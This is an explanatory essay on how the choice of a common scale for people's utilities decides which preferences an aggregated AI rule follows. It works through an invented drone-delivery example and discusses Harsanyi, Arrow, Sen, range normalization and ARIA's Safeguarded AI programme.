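# How the scaling of people's utilities decides whose preferences an AI rule follows

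## Why preferences cannot be added without a common scale

An aggregated AI rule is one rule that an AI system follows on behalf of many people who disagree about what it should do. For example, a city that allows delivery drones needs a single rule about night flights, and a company that trains a chatbot needs a single policy on which answers to withhold. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers many procedures for producing such a rule. The most familiar one adds up the scores that each person gives the options and picks the option with the highest total.

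Quantities can be added only if they share a unit. The areas of two fields can be added because a hectare is the same size in both, but nobody has shown that one person's 7 out of 10 represents as strong a preference as another's 7. Whoever adds the scores therefore also decides, knowingly or not, how much one person's points count relative to another's. That decision can change which option wins even if nobody's preferences change.

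When stakeholders disagree about how much bias to tolerate in software that filters job applications, every answer is a number on the same measure, so the median has a clear meaning. For numerical limits like this, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends median-based procedures, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic votes. The paper calls choosing the measures and the limits together an open problem, and a drone rule that settles both noise and coverage poses that harder problem.

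Chatbot developers also aggregate people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's outputs, and developers fit one reward function to all the choices, then train the model to score well on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes a single true reward function behind everyone's choices, apart from noise. When people differ in what they value, fitting one function to their choices aggregates their preferences in an opaque way.

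### A programme that set out to aggregate

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme with the idea of a gatekeeper, a system that monitors other AI agents and checks their behaviour against a formal model of the world and a safety specification. The specification states formally what an AI system must or must not do. For example, it might set an upper bound on the probability of some harm compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to pick that bound, and the people who live with the system will not agree on it.

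ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an October 2024 call for proposals, set aside £3.4 million for two to six teams to work on such questions for up to 18 months. Its open problems included social choice mechanisms and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals, risk tolerances and preferences differ irreconcilably. ARIA suggested, as one approach, combining "reach-avoid" specifications, which state what the system should reach and what it should avoid, into one function that scores every possible trajectory of the system. Such a function has to set how much one stakeholder's score counts relative to another's. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six recipient teams. One of them, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, has a project called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" (ASPAI).

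The programme then changed direction. According to Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the planned machine-learning strand, moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first field of application. The sociotechnical work belongs to the tooling strand, whose existing contracts, funding and objectives did not change, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann still lists preference elicitation and aggregation first among the strand's open challenges, and now adds that information about people's risk attitudes will often be partial or uncertain. Under the 2024 call's timetable, the projects' 18 months ended in September 2026; the programme ends in late 2027.

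### Eight residents choose a drone rule

An invented example shows where the unit of utility enters the calculation. Eight residents must choose one rule for a drone delivery service. The rule either bans or allows night flights, and it sets either a wide or a narrow service area. Three residents care only about quiet nights. The other five care only about getting more service, which both night flights and a wide area provide.

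| Rule | Night flights | Area | Score from each of 3 night residents | Score from each of 5 service residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | banned | wide | 10 | 5 |
| B | allowed | wide | 0 | 10 |
| C | banned | narrow | 10 | 0 |
| D | allowed | narrow | 0 | 5 |

Each column of scores is a utility function: numbers that represent one person's preferences. How much the numbers mean depends on which preferences they have to represent. If only a resident's ranking of the rules matters, any numbers that preserve the ranking will do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, recall a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, under which a well-behaved ranking has infinitely many utility functions, and any strictly increasing transformation of one gives another. For example, a service resident's scores for A, B, C and D could be 5, 10, 0 and 5 or 1, 1000, 0 and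 1, since both sets give the same ranking.

Choices between lotteries narrow down which numbers can represent a person's preferences. If a resident is indifferent between A for certain and a coin toss that yields B or C, A belongs exactly halfway between B and C. With B at 10 and C at 0, A gets 5. If she needed a 70 per cent chance of B before giving up A, it would get 7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing an expected score of this kind. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) use the same framework to choose between AI deployments, arguing that any deployment yields a distribution of outcomes rather than a single one.

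The 5 now has a meaning, but the 10 and the 0 still do not. A lottery's expected score is the sum of each option's probability times its utility u. If we replace u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the new expected score is a times the old one, plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. Every lottery that ranked above another still does, so the two functions describe the same preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result also includes the converse, that two functions representing the same choices between lotteries can differ only by such an a and b.

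A person's utility scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The night residents, for example, judge any lottery by its chance of a ban, so scores of 10 and 0, 7 and 3, or 1 and 0 for the two outcomes all describe their preferences perfectly. We can compare two thermometers by putting them in the same water, but we have no equivalent test for comparing two people's satisfaction.

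### The exchange rate and the tipping point

Let the exchange rate r be the number of service-group points that one night-group point counts for. Measured in service-group points, the totals are:

- A: 30r + 25
- B: 50
- C: 30r
- D: 25

C always trails A by 25 points, and D always trails B by 25, so neither can win whatever the rate r. A offers the same nights as C with more service, and B does the same compared with D, so no resident loses if C and D are dropped. That leaves A against B. A's night ban gains the three night residents 30 of their own points in total and loses the five service residents 25 of theirs. A therefore wins when 30r exceeds 25, which puts the tipping point at r = 25/30, or about 0.83.

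Adding the scores in the table as they stand sets r at 1, and A wins by 55 to 50. Now suppose the night residents avoid the ends of a scale, so on the city's form they give 7 to both rules with a ban and 3 to both rules without one. Their preferences are the same as before, since 7 and 3 are 10 and 0 rescaled with a = 0.4 and b = 3. The raw totals are now 46 for A, 59 for B, 21 for C and 34 for D. The extra 3 points per person add 9 to every rule, so they don't affect the ranking. The result changes because 0.4 has become the exchange rate. The ban now adds 12 points to the night residents' total and takes 25 from everyone else's, so B wins and night flights go ahead.

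An auditor who saw only the totals, 59 against 46, would think the win was comfortable and could not tell that it depends on how three people fill in forms. Those three would have won if they had spread their scores over more than 8.3 of the ten points. Printing the same 0-to-10 scale on every form does not help, because it limits which numbers people can write without settling what they mean by them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who assume that everyone reports utilities within fixed limits, warn that this "does not imply measurability or comparability".

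### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that the group, like each of its members, has preferences between lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. From these assumptions he derived that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

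By the second assumption, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in any proportion averages their lists in that proportion and, by the first assumption, averages the group's utilities in the same way. The group's utility is therefore a linear function of the list, which means it is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and none opposes, the weights are positive.

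Harsanyi's result is a strong reason to add utilities, but it does not determine the weights. In the drone example, his conditions hold for the sum at every positive rate r, including r = 1, which selects A, and r = 0.4, which selects B. Requiring equal weights does not solve this. A weight of 1 on scores from 0 to 10 is the same as a weight of 2.5 on scores from 0 to 4, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Even then, requiring them is a moral position. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting, population weighting, consensus and max-min welfare (choosing whatever is best for the worst-off) as procedures that encode different normative priorities, and states that in high-stakes settings the choice may need participatory or institutional justification.

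Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, also objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers need not be read as amounts of welfare, because they reflect attitudes to risk as well. Suppose the five service residents value deliveries exactly as before but dislike gambling, so that each would give up A only for at least a 70 per cent chance of B. A's score from each of them rises to 7, they now lose 15 points in total from the ban, and the tipping point drops from 0.83 to 0.5. A builder who elicits scores with lotteries can therefore expect cautious people to look easier to please with a compromise.

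### Arrow, Sen and the information a rule needs

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow held that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning, so he considered collective rules based only on each person's ranking of the options. Conitzer and colleagues set out his conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and must return a complete and consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. And the collective order of two options must depend only on how people order those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preference always prevails.

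Real voting methods avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the choice of method can then change the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known methods produce three different winners.

Sen asked in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) whether Arrow's impossibility result could be avoided by letting the rule use people's utility functions instead of their rankings. He described the information in those functions by stating which rescalings must leave the rule's result unchanged. Preferences over lotteries determine a person's utility function only up to multiplying it by a positive number a and adding a number b. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds if the rule's result must stay the same when each person's function is rescaled with her own a and b. Measuring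 how strongly each person feels on her own scale therefore does not avoid the impossibility.

Independence requires the rule's choice between A and B to depend only on people's scores for those two options. In the drone example, a night resident scores A at 10 and B at 0, but the right a and b can turn these scores into 7 and 3, 0.1 and 0, or any other two numbers with the first above the second. If none of these changes may affect the result, the rule can use only the fact that she prefers A to B, which is a ranking, so Arrow's proof applies again.

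One way out is again to give up independence, by basing each person's unit on her scores for the other options. Range normalization does this by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and variance normalization does it by giving everyone's scores the same spread. The other way is to assert a comparison between people outright. Sen's classification, which other economists extended in the 1970s, matches each such assertion with the rules it makes possible.

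| Rescaling that must make no difference | What the numbers then show | What Arrow's other conditions allow |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function, different for each person | Each person's ranking | Dictatorship |
| a·u + b, each person with her own a and b | Also the relative size of a person's own gains | Dictatorship |
| a·u + b, one a for everybody, each person with her own b | How one person's gain compares with another's | Sums, weighted or not |
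| Any increasing function, the same for everybody | Who is better off than whom | Max-min, among others |
| a·u + b, one a and one b for everybody | Both gains and levels | Sums, max-min and mixtures of the two |

The sum therefore needs a shared unit but not a shared zero. Adding 100 to every score the night residents give does not change which rule the sum picks, but it does change which rule max-min picks. On the original table, max-min picks A, where the lowest score is 5, over B, where it is 0. With the extra 100 points, the service residents have the lowest score under every rule, and max-min switches to B.

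Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an AI agent that governs on people's behalf aligned if it always acts to maximize expected social welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. Under conditions close to Arrow's, plus the requirement that welfare not depend on which person has which utility, welfare has to be a power mean of individual utilities. Depending on the mean's parameter, this can be the plain average, the lowest utility or the geometric mean. The allowed values of the parameter depend mostly on which comparisons the utilities support. An engineer who adopted their definition of alignment would have to make a claim about how people's utilities can be compared before the word "aligned" had a meaning.

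### What the ARIA project built

Most of what ASPAI's members had published by late 2026 avoids claiming a common scale. Choo and colleagues, including ASPAI member Paul Goldberg, give each stakeholder a minimum standard on her own scale. They look for a lottery over deployments that meets every standard, asking stakeholders only to say yes or no to each proposal. Rescaling a stakeholder's utilities and standard together changes none of her answers, so the method doesn't need to compare one person's utilities with another's. The drawback is that a single stakeholder can block every proposal. In one of their examples, two people each insist on at least a 60 per cent chance of a different option, and the method can only certify that no acceptable lottery exists.

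In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to. Their proposed rules use each person's ranking of the options and which ones they find acceptable, and let a minority block a share of the options in proportion to its size. For comparison, they tested a rule that adds utilities, admitting an option when its average utility exceeds the voters' average approval threshold. In 27 of 60 test cases built from a survey of 301 people about kidney allocation, this rule admitted at least one option that a coalition could have blocked with less than its proportional share of vetoes. These results don't prove that the units of utility caused this, since simple majority approval, which doesn't compare people's utilities, did the same in 37 cases.

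A further paper with ASPAI funding, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries (2026)*, has a different aim, stated in its subtitle as "Minimizing Aggregated Violation Distances". When a lottery falls short of several people's standards by different amounts, combining the shortfalls requires a common unit for comparing them.

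## Deciding what the common scale is for

If the city puts each resident's scores on a 0-to-10 scale, with the resident's worst rule at 0 and best at 10, an official could defend this in three ways. She might believe that every resident has the same amount at stake. She might accept that some have more at stake but still want everyone to have equal influence. Or she might think that there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, and that the city just needs an agreed way to count. The formula is the same in each case, so nobody can tell from it which reason she has.

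Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish these aims, which we can call reporting, fairness and convention. They write mainly about moral uncertainty, where a person unsure which moral theory is true has to weigh theories that score options in different units. Comparing different people's utilities is a problem of the same form. They take no position on which aim is right, but someone building an AI rule has to, because the aim determines which objections to a scale are relevant.

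If the scale is a report of how much each resident has at stake, someone who relies on night flights for urgent medicine can object that it is false. If she shows that she has more at stake than her neighbours, the city would have to change the numbers. If the scale is a fairness device meant to give residents equal influence, her evidence does not refute it, because the city never claimed that the stakes were equal. She has to argue that equal influence is the wrong aim when needs differ so much. If the scale is a convention, she can ask why the city chose it and whether the people who chose it knew who would win.

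Sen objected that the worst-to-best scale has an equally symmetric rival, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes her scores add up to 1. On the four drone rules the two conventions agree, because every resident's scores add up to 20. If D, which nobody prefers to B, is taken off the list, the night residents' scores still add up to 20, but the service residents' add up to 15. Under Sen's alternative, a night point is then worth 15/20, or 0.75, of a service point. That is below the tipping point of 0.83, so B wins, while A still wins on the worst-to-best scale.

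Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that such scales can be ranked by how well they give each party an equal say. That is a standard of fairness, so it helps only an official who has already chosen fairness as her aim. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, but he himself compared this to adding 20 apples to 20 pears, in a passage that Binmore (2009) quotes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

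### Are there facts to report?

Lionel Robbins did much to persuade economists that science cannot compare people's satisfaction. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that introspection shows a person only her own satisfaction, so any comparison between people is a value judgment. An article in Mises Wire uses his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, to correct the common reading that he called such comparisons meaningless. In that comment, Robbins described the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

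An official who agreed with Robbins could still set an exchange rate, as long as she did not present it as a scientific finding. Drakopoulos (1989) reports in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that some economists did much the same, accepting that comparisons are value judgments and basing policy on them anyway. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds that Robbins's arguments do not support so strict a separation. One of those arguments is David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Under this principle, the official could not derive the right drone rule from facts about whose preference is stronger, but the principle does not show that there are no such facts.

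Harsanyi thought that there are, and that we estimate them all the time. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes, he would consider which of his friends would enjoy it most. In harder cases he imagines being in the other person's place with the other person's tastes. He writes person i's utility in situation A as

U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i)

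A_i is her position, meaning her resources and circumstances in that situation. R_i covers everything in her genes, education and experience that explains why her tastes differ from other people's. V stands for the psychological laws that turn A_i and R_i into a level of utility. Since R_i contains all the differences between people, V is the same for everybody and provides a common scale. An official using this method would ask how much she would mind the drones if she had a particular resident's house, early shifts and light sleep.

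Nobody knows V, so everyone has to use a personal estimate of it. Harsanyi expected significant errors, especially in comparisons between people of different cultures, but he denied that being easy to get wrong makes a comparison meaningless. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. In his 1955 paper, he also held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information about individuals is available.

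The weak point is the step from "V is the same for everybody" to a common unit. Multiplying V by a positive number that depends only on R changes the exchange rates between people but nobody's choices, so data about choices can't show which version is right. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman 1995) makes a related objection. We roughly have laws that explain why a light sleeper wants quiet, but we lack laws for measuring how far the world satisfies that want on a scale she shares with other people. Asking people whom they would rather be doesn't help either. If someone would rather be Ira than Jill because she thinks Ira is better off, her preference depends on that judgment and cannot support it.

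Everyday agreement between friends about whose preference is stronger is weaker evidence that utilities can be compared than it seems. Narens and Luce (1983) suspect that the intuition that we can compare utilities comes from such agreement, and argue that the intuition is probably wrong.

Harsanyi's defenders could look beyond choices and measure feelings directly. They would then have to say whether the scale measures how much people want something or how much they enjoy getting it. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, noted that people sometimes want things that turn out not to satisfy them, so the two need not be proportional. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring feelings in units of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Yew-Kwang Ng uses this unit to defend comparisons between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal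 Utility Comparisons*. According to Argenziano and Gilboa, in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, these just-noticeable differences can make such comparisons meaningful, though this does not show that comparisons should rest on them. Suppose a night resident can notice twenty steps between her worst and best nights, and a service resident only ten between her worst and best service. Counting steps then sets the exchange rate at 2, which gives night residents more influence because their hearing is sharper.

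### Hausman's zero-one rule

Hausman's target is the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, whatever she feels. On this theory, her utility only indicates where an outcome stands in her ranking. The bottom of the ranking satisfies none of her preferences, and another person's bottom cannot be lower, because "lower" would require some quantity other than satisfied preferences. By the same reasoning, everyone's top is equal. If preferences fit a bounded utility function, each person's bottom must therefore be 0 and her top 1. If utility is unbounded, everyone is infinitely far from both the top and the bottom, and no comparison is possible.

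Hausman derives this zero-one rule without appealing to fairness, so it belongs to the reporting aim, but he does not recommend it. The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than a neighbour in the same circumstances who is less good at it. Two people at the same point in their rankings often don't seem equally well off. He concludes that we should reject the preference theory of welfare. The city cannot apply his argument to its own form, because the form's four drone rules do not include anyone's best or worst conceivable life.

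Ruth Weintraub's reply in the same journal, *Mind*, a year later, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only candidate. She also objects to his demand that any theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, which she thinks would undermine other plausible theories too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the claim that only one rule is possible, because a scale can equalize the spread of people's utilities instead of their range. Hausman could answer that such a scale may put one person's lowest utility below another's, which he thinks makes no sense if utility is just preference.

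### Comparing without an exact rate

These disputes are mostly about exact comparisons, which the city may not need. In 1970, Sen proposed partial comparability, which allows a range of exchange rates and accepts a result only if every rate in the range supports it. His example was Nero playing music while Rome burned. We can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing the exact rate between Nero's delight and the other Romans' suffering, as long as we rule out extreme rates.

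In the drone example, suppose everyone accepts that a night point is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 service points. C then totals at most 45 and B totals 50, so B beats C at every rate in that range, even though the night residents prefer C. The range doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because it includes 0.83, the rate at which their ranking flips. If the lower limit were 1, A would beat both B and C throughout the range.

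Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, assumes we can sometimes judge that one person's change improves her welfare more than another change improves someone else's, but often cannot tell. He requires only that these judgments be consistent. For example, if one change is a bigger gain than another, undoing it must be a bigger loss. He then ranks one policy's effects above another's only if every utility function that fits these judgments gives that order. Under certain conditions, this ranking contains exactly the conclusions that every impartial ranking respecting individual gains must share.

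Keeping all the utility functions leaves many policies unranked. Pivato shows that leaving some out can give a more complete ranking, and he allows people to do this for moral reasons, for instance because they want health to count twice as much as education. An official who must choose between A and B has to do something similar. Raising the lower limit from 0.5 to 1 settles the choice in favor of A, so the reasons for that limit deserve more scrutiny than the rest of the calculation.

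### Enormous stakes and modest wishes

Suppose the resident who needs urgent medicine is one of the five service residents, and her gains are really k times those in the table. She then scores A at 5k and B at 10k. A's total is 50 + 5k and B's is 40 + 10k, so B wins if k is more than 2. At k = 3, B wins by 70 to 65. If the city puts her back on the same 0-to-10 scale as everyone else, the calculation no longer reflects her medical need, and A wins by 55 to 50.

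Reporting her stakes in full is also a problem, because her preference then decides the outcome whatever the other seven residents want. At k = 100, she gains 500 points from B over A, while each of them can gain or lose at most 10. The philosopher Robert Nozick called someone like this a utility monster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the example to explain the fairness aim. Someone who believes that the monster's preferences really are that strong may still scale them down because it seems unfair to let her dictate the outcome. Protected values, which a person refuses to trade for anything, are even harder to handle. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines one person who believes that heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who believes that nobody may restrict how people drive. If an AI measured both views as infinitely strong, it could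 not add them up, and capping their strength would distort them.

The totals also can't show whether a high score reflects need or exaggeration. A resident who wants takeaway food at midnight and writes 15 for A and 30 for B produces the same totals as the patient at k = 3. To tell them apart, the city would need other evidence, such as a prescription, and it would then be comparing needs by public criteria instead of comparing the strength of preferences. A fixed scale limits what people gain by exaggerating but does not remove the incentive. For example, if all five service residents wrote 3 instead of 5 for A, B would win by 50 to 45.

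People's preferences can also get more weight when they take part more often. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, and a vocal minority taught it to write obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each person one vote might have produced better results.

Deprivation can make people ask for less. Suppose two of the three night residents have lived beside a motorway for years and no longer expect quiet. They score rules with a night ban at 2 and the others at 0. If the city adds the raw scores, A gets 39 and B wins with 50. Stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 10 restores A's win, so equal influence protects people who have learned to ask for little. But if the two have stopped caring and score every rule 0, stretching their scores would mean dividing by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such scores unchanged, so A gets 35 and B wins.

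The city can't tell from the scores whether it should count the quiet that these residents would have wanted if they had lived somewhere else. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that when someone changes her mind after learning more, her new preferences are better informed than the old ones, but this isn't so when her preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. An AI system that serves her adapted preferences would build on the effects of that environment. A system that serves other preferences needs an account of which changes in preference are legitimate, and it isn't obvious how to provide one.

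### Why the choice is political

The choice of scale is political because it distributes power among people who disagree. In the drone example, it can decide whether the night residents or the service residents get their way. Data alone cannot settle the choice, since two people could agree about how badly each resident sleeps and how much each needs deliveries, and still disagree about whether influence should be equal, depend on how much each resident has at stake, or favour the worst-off.

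Some scales are still better than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that we can generally compare people's preferences, accept some comparisons. For example, if one person's choice not to wear a mask saves him some inconvenience but makes another person severely ill, the illness should count for more. A scale that treated the two as equal would be wrong whether it was a report, a fairness device or a convention. Harsanyi goes further and claims that very few public decisions depend on the most difficult comparisons. He may be right about large differences in need, but the drone decision depends on whether the rate is above or below 0.83. Obvious cases can rule out a rate of 0.01 or 100, but they still leave a wide range of possible rates on both sides of 0.83.

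Designers of AI systems sometimes hope to avoid such judgments by having the system learn its ethics from society. Baum argues that this is impossible, because society has no single aggregate view to learn. He identifies three decisions that designers must make first:

- **Standing:** whose views count. A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers ignores everyone else who is affected by its emissions.
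- **Measurement:** how the designers find out what those views are. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while a car that asked how she thinks she should drive would save energy.
- **Aggregation:** how the designers combine the views. Letting a strong preference held by 10 per cent of people outweigh a weak one held by 60 per cent requires comparing strength between people.

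Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because what it decides would depend on how they set it up. Similarly, many countries first gave women the vote through elections in which only men could vote. The decisions also affect one another. If the city's form left out a teenager who shares the night residents' preferences, including her would lower the tipping point from 0.83 to 25/40, or 0.625. At an exchange rate of 0.7, this would change the winner from B to A.

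Baum concludes that aggregating people's views can reduce how much designers impose their own, but cannot prevent it. He thinks this weakens the case for aggregation over building in an ethical view directly. But a city that aggregates its residents' views still gives them some say over the rule, which they would not have if the designers wrote their own ethics into the drones.

### Are summed preferences the wrong target?

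Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to adding up people's utilities, even on an agreed scale. They distinguish people's preferences about their own welfare from their preferences about what is best all things considered, and both from the answers a particular method elicits. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The sum of these answers may measure their enjoyment, but it leaves out their views on the copyright holders' rights. The problem is worse for judgments of harm. If most of the people rating a model's outputs do not notice some kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their combined ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

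They propose that AI systems follow standards that the people affected negotiate for each role, such as a possible veto for copyright holders over the use of their work. The standards would be justified on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences. Without agreement on how to compare preferences, a small group would be left to choose the weights. In the drone example, residents might agree to ban night flights except for urgent medicine. Adding up utilities could not have selected that rule, because it was not among the four options being compared.

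If people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would hypothetically agree on. Somebody then has to decide what those norms are and whose objections are reasonable. The exception for medicine would help the patient without any exchange rate, but the other four service residents would still lose the late deliveries they wanted. To call their objection unreasonable, someone has to weigh those deliveries against the three night residents' sleep.

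## Scaling each person from worst to best

Range normalization sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1, and places the other options in proportion between them. If u_i(x) is person i's score for option x, her normalized score is

s_i(x) = (u_i(x) − worst_i) / (best_i − worst_i)

where worst_i and best_i are the lowest and highest scores she gives to anything on the list. Relative utilitarianism adds up everyone's normalized scores and picks the option with the highest total.

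If someone replaces her scores u with a·u + b, b cancels in both differences and a cancels in the ratio, so s_i stays the same. The night residents who wrote 7 and 3 on the city's form get the same normalized scores as if they had written 10 and 0, so avoiding the ends of the scale no longer reduces their influence.

For the four drone rules, this scaling divides every score in the original table by ten, so the totals are 5.5 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C and 2.5 for D. A wins although five of the eight residents prefer B, because moving from A to B takes each night resident from the top of her range to the bottom but each service resident only from the middle to the top.

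After normalization, one of a person's original points is worth 1 divided by her range. The exchange rate between a night point and a service point is therefore the service residents' range divided by the night residents' range. Here both ranges are 10, so the rate is 1, above the tipping point of 0.83.

### Three arguments for equal ranges

Harsanyi's theorem produces a weighted sum but leaves the weights open, so a defender of relative utilitarianism needs a reason to weight every normalized score equally. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) looked for one in *Relative Utilitarianism* and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. The main change lets the collective ranking of A and B depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other, which part of Arrow's independence condition forbids.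 In support, Dhillon and Mertens quote the argument that we can tell how strong a preference is only by comparing both options with others.

Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker kind of independence, which applies only to redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone regards it as equivalent to the same lottery over the other options. Suppose the city also has to paint the landing pads green, blue or red, and only one resident cares. She likes green best and red least, so for her blue is equivalent to some lottery between green and red, and everyone else is indifferent among all three. Dhillon and Mertens hold that if she comes to like blue a little more, the weight of her preferences against other people's should not change, because the city can still bring about the same combinations of utilities.

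Much of the fairness claim depends on that reason, because it implies that only the combinations of utilities matter. Someone can reject it by insisting that the options themselves also matter, for instance whether a night flight carries medicine or takeaway food.

Dhillon and Mertens also require continuity, meaning roughly that small changes in preferences should not cause jumps in the collective ranking. According to Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, without this condition the other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many people share her preferences. This matters for the drone residents because the three night residents share the same preferences. The condition has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the simplest sense. Börgers and Choo give an example in which two people's scores for three options are (1,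 0.5 + e, 0) and (0, 0.5 − 0.5e, 1). The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5e and 1, so the middle option wins for every positive e, however small, but all three tie at e = 0.

Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by asking what a planner's choices reveal. They measure how much of one person's chance of her best outcome the planner would trade for another person's chance of hers, with the chance of the worst outcome making up the difference. Harsanyi's conditions leave the planner free to choose these rates separately for every set of preferences. She could give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, as a kind of minority protection, or little weight to someone she thinks has bad taste. Three axioms remove this freedom:

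- **Separability:** the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. This excludes the minority protection.
- **Invariance:** changing someone's view of a redundant option, as with the blue paint, leaves her rates unchanged. A series of such changes can turn any of her possible preferences into any other, so her weight cannot depend on her taste.
- **Anonymity:** the planner treats people symmetrically, which makes all the weights equal.

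Separability is the easiest of these axioms to reject. The night residents are outnumbered on a matter that affects their sleep, and a city might want to give them more weight for that reason. Börgers and Choo do not argue against doing so. They present their axioms as a possible description of how planners choose, and say that the axioms' moral plausibility is irrelevant to their purpose. Their proof also requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so with eight residents it would apply only if there were at least 49 rules to choose from.

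Karni and Weymark (2024) state the fairness claim explicitly in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. To score an option for a person, they find the lottery between her best and worst outcomes that she considers exactly as good as the option. Her normalized score for the option is the lottery's chance of the best outcome, and the strength of her preference between two options is the difference between their scores. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too.

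Suppose that only one night resident and one service resident live in the city. C is the best rule for the night resident and the worst for the service resident, and B is the reverse. Their preferences between B and C both have strength 1, so the city must be indifferent between the two. Under Harsanyi's theorem the city adds weighted scores, and B and C can tie only if the two weights are equal. A then wins with 1.5, against 1 each for B and C. The general proof repeats this step for every pair of people, using lotteries to find two options on which their preferences are equally strong. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had claimed that equal weights could be derived only by comparing what a rule does with different sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark need just one set, because they treat strength of preference as part of the information.

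A critic can reject Karni and Weymark's measure of strength because, by that measure, the patient who needs medicine cannot prefer her best rule to her worst more strongly than a neighbour with a mild liking for fast delivery prefers theirs. Karni and Weymark accept this. They write that their method treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not, and they cite Robbins's 1938 comment that such an assumption rests on ethics, not science. They offer three reasons for measuring strength by probabilities, including simplicity, but call all three contentious. They do not claim that their axioms are a compelling argument for using the rule.

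Karni and Weymark's theorem, like Börgers and Choo's, requires that for each person there are two lotteries between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. The three night residents have identical preferences, so no such pair exists for any of them. The impartiality axiom therefore doesn't apply to the eight residents, and accepting it leaves the exchange rate undetermined. Adding options that concern only one resident, such as where to put a landing pad on her street, could fix this, but it could also change the scale.

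### Whoever lists the options can set the scale

Suppose the delivery company proposes a fifth rule, E, with a narrow service area and low night flights. The night residents hate the low flights and score E at −10, while the service residents score it at 5. Nobody prefers E to either A or B. But E is now the night residents' worst option, so their range grows from 10 to 20 and B moves up to the middle of it. The new totals are A 5.5, B 6.5, C 3, D 4 and E 2.5, so B wins even though E comes last.

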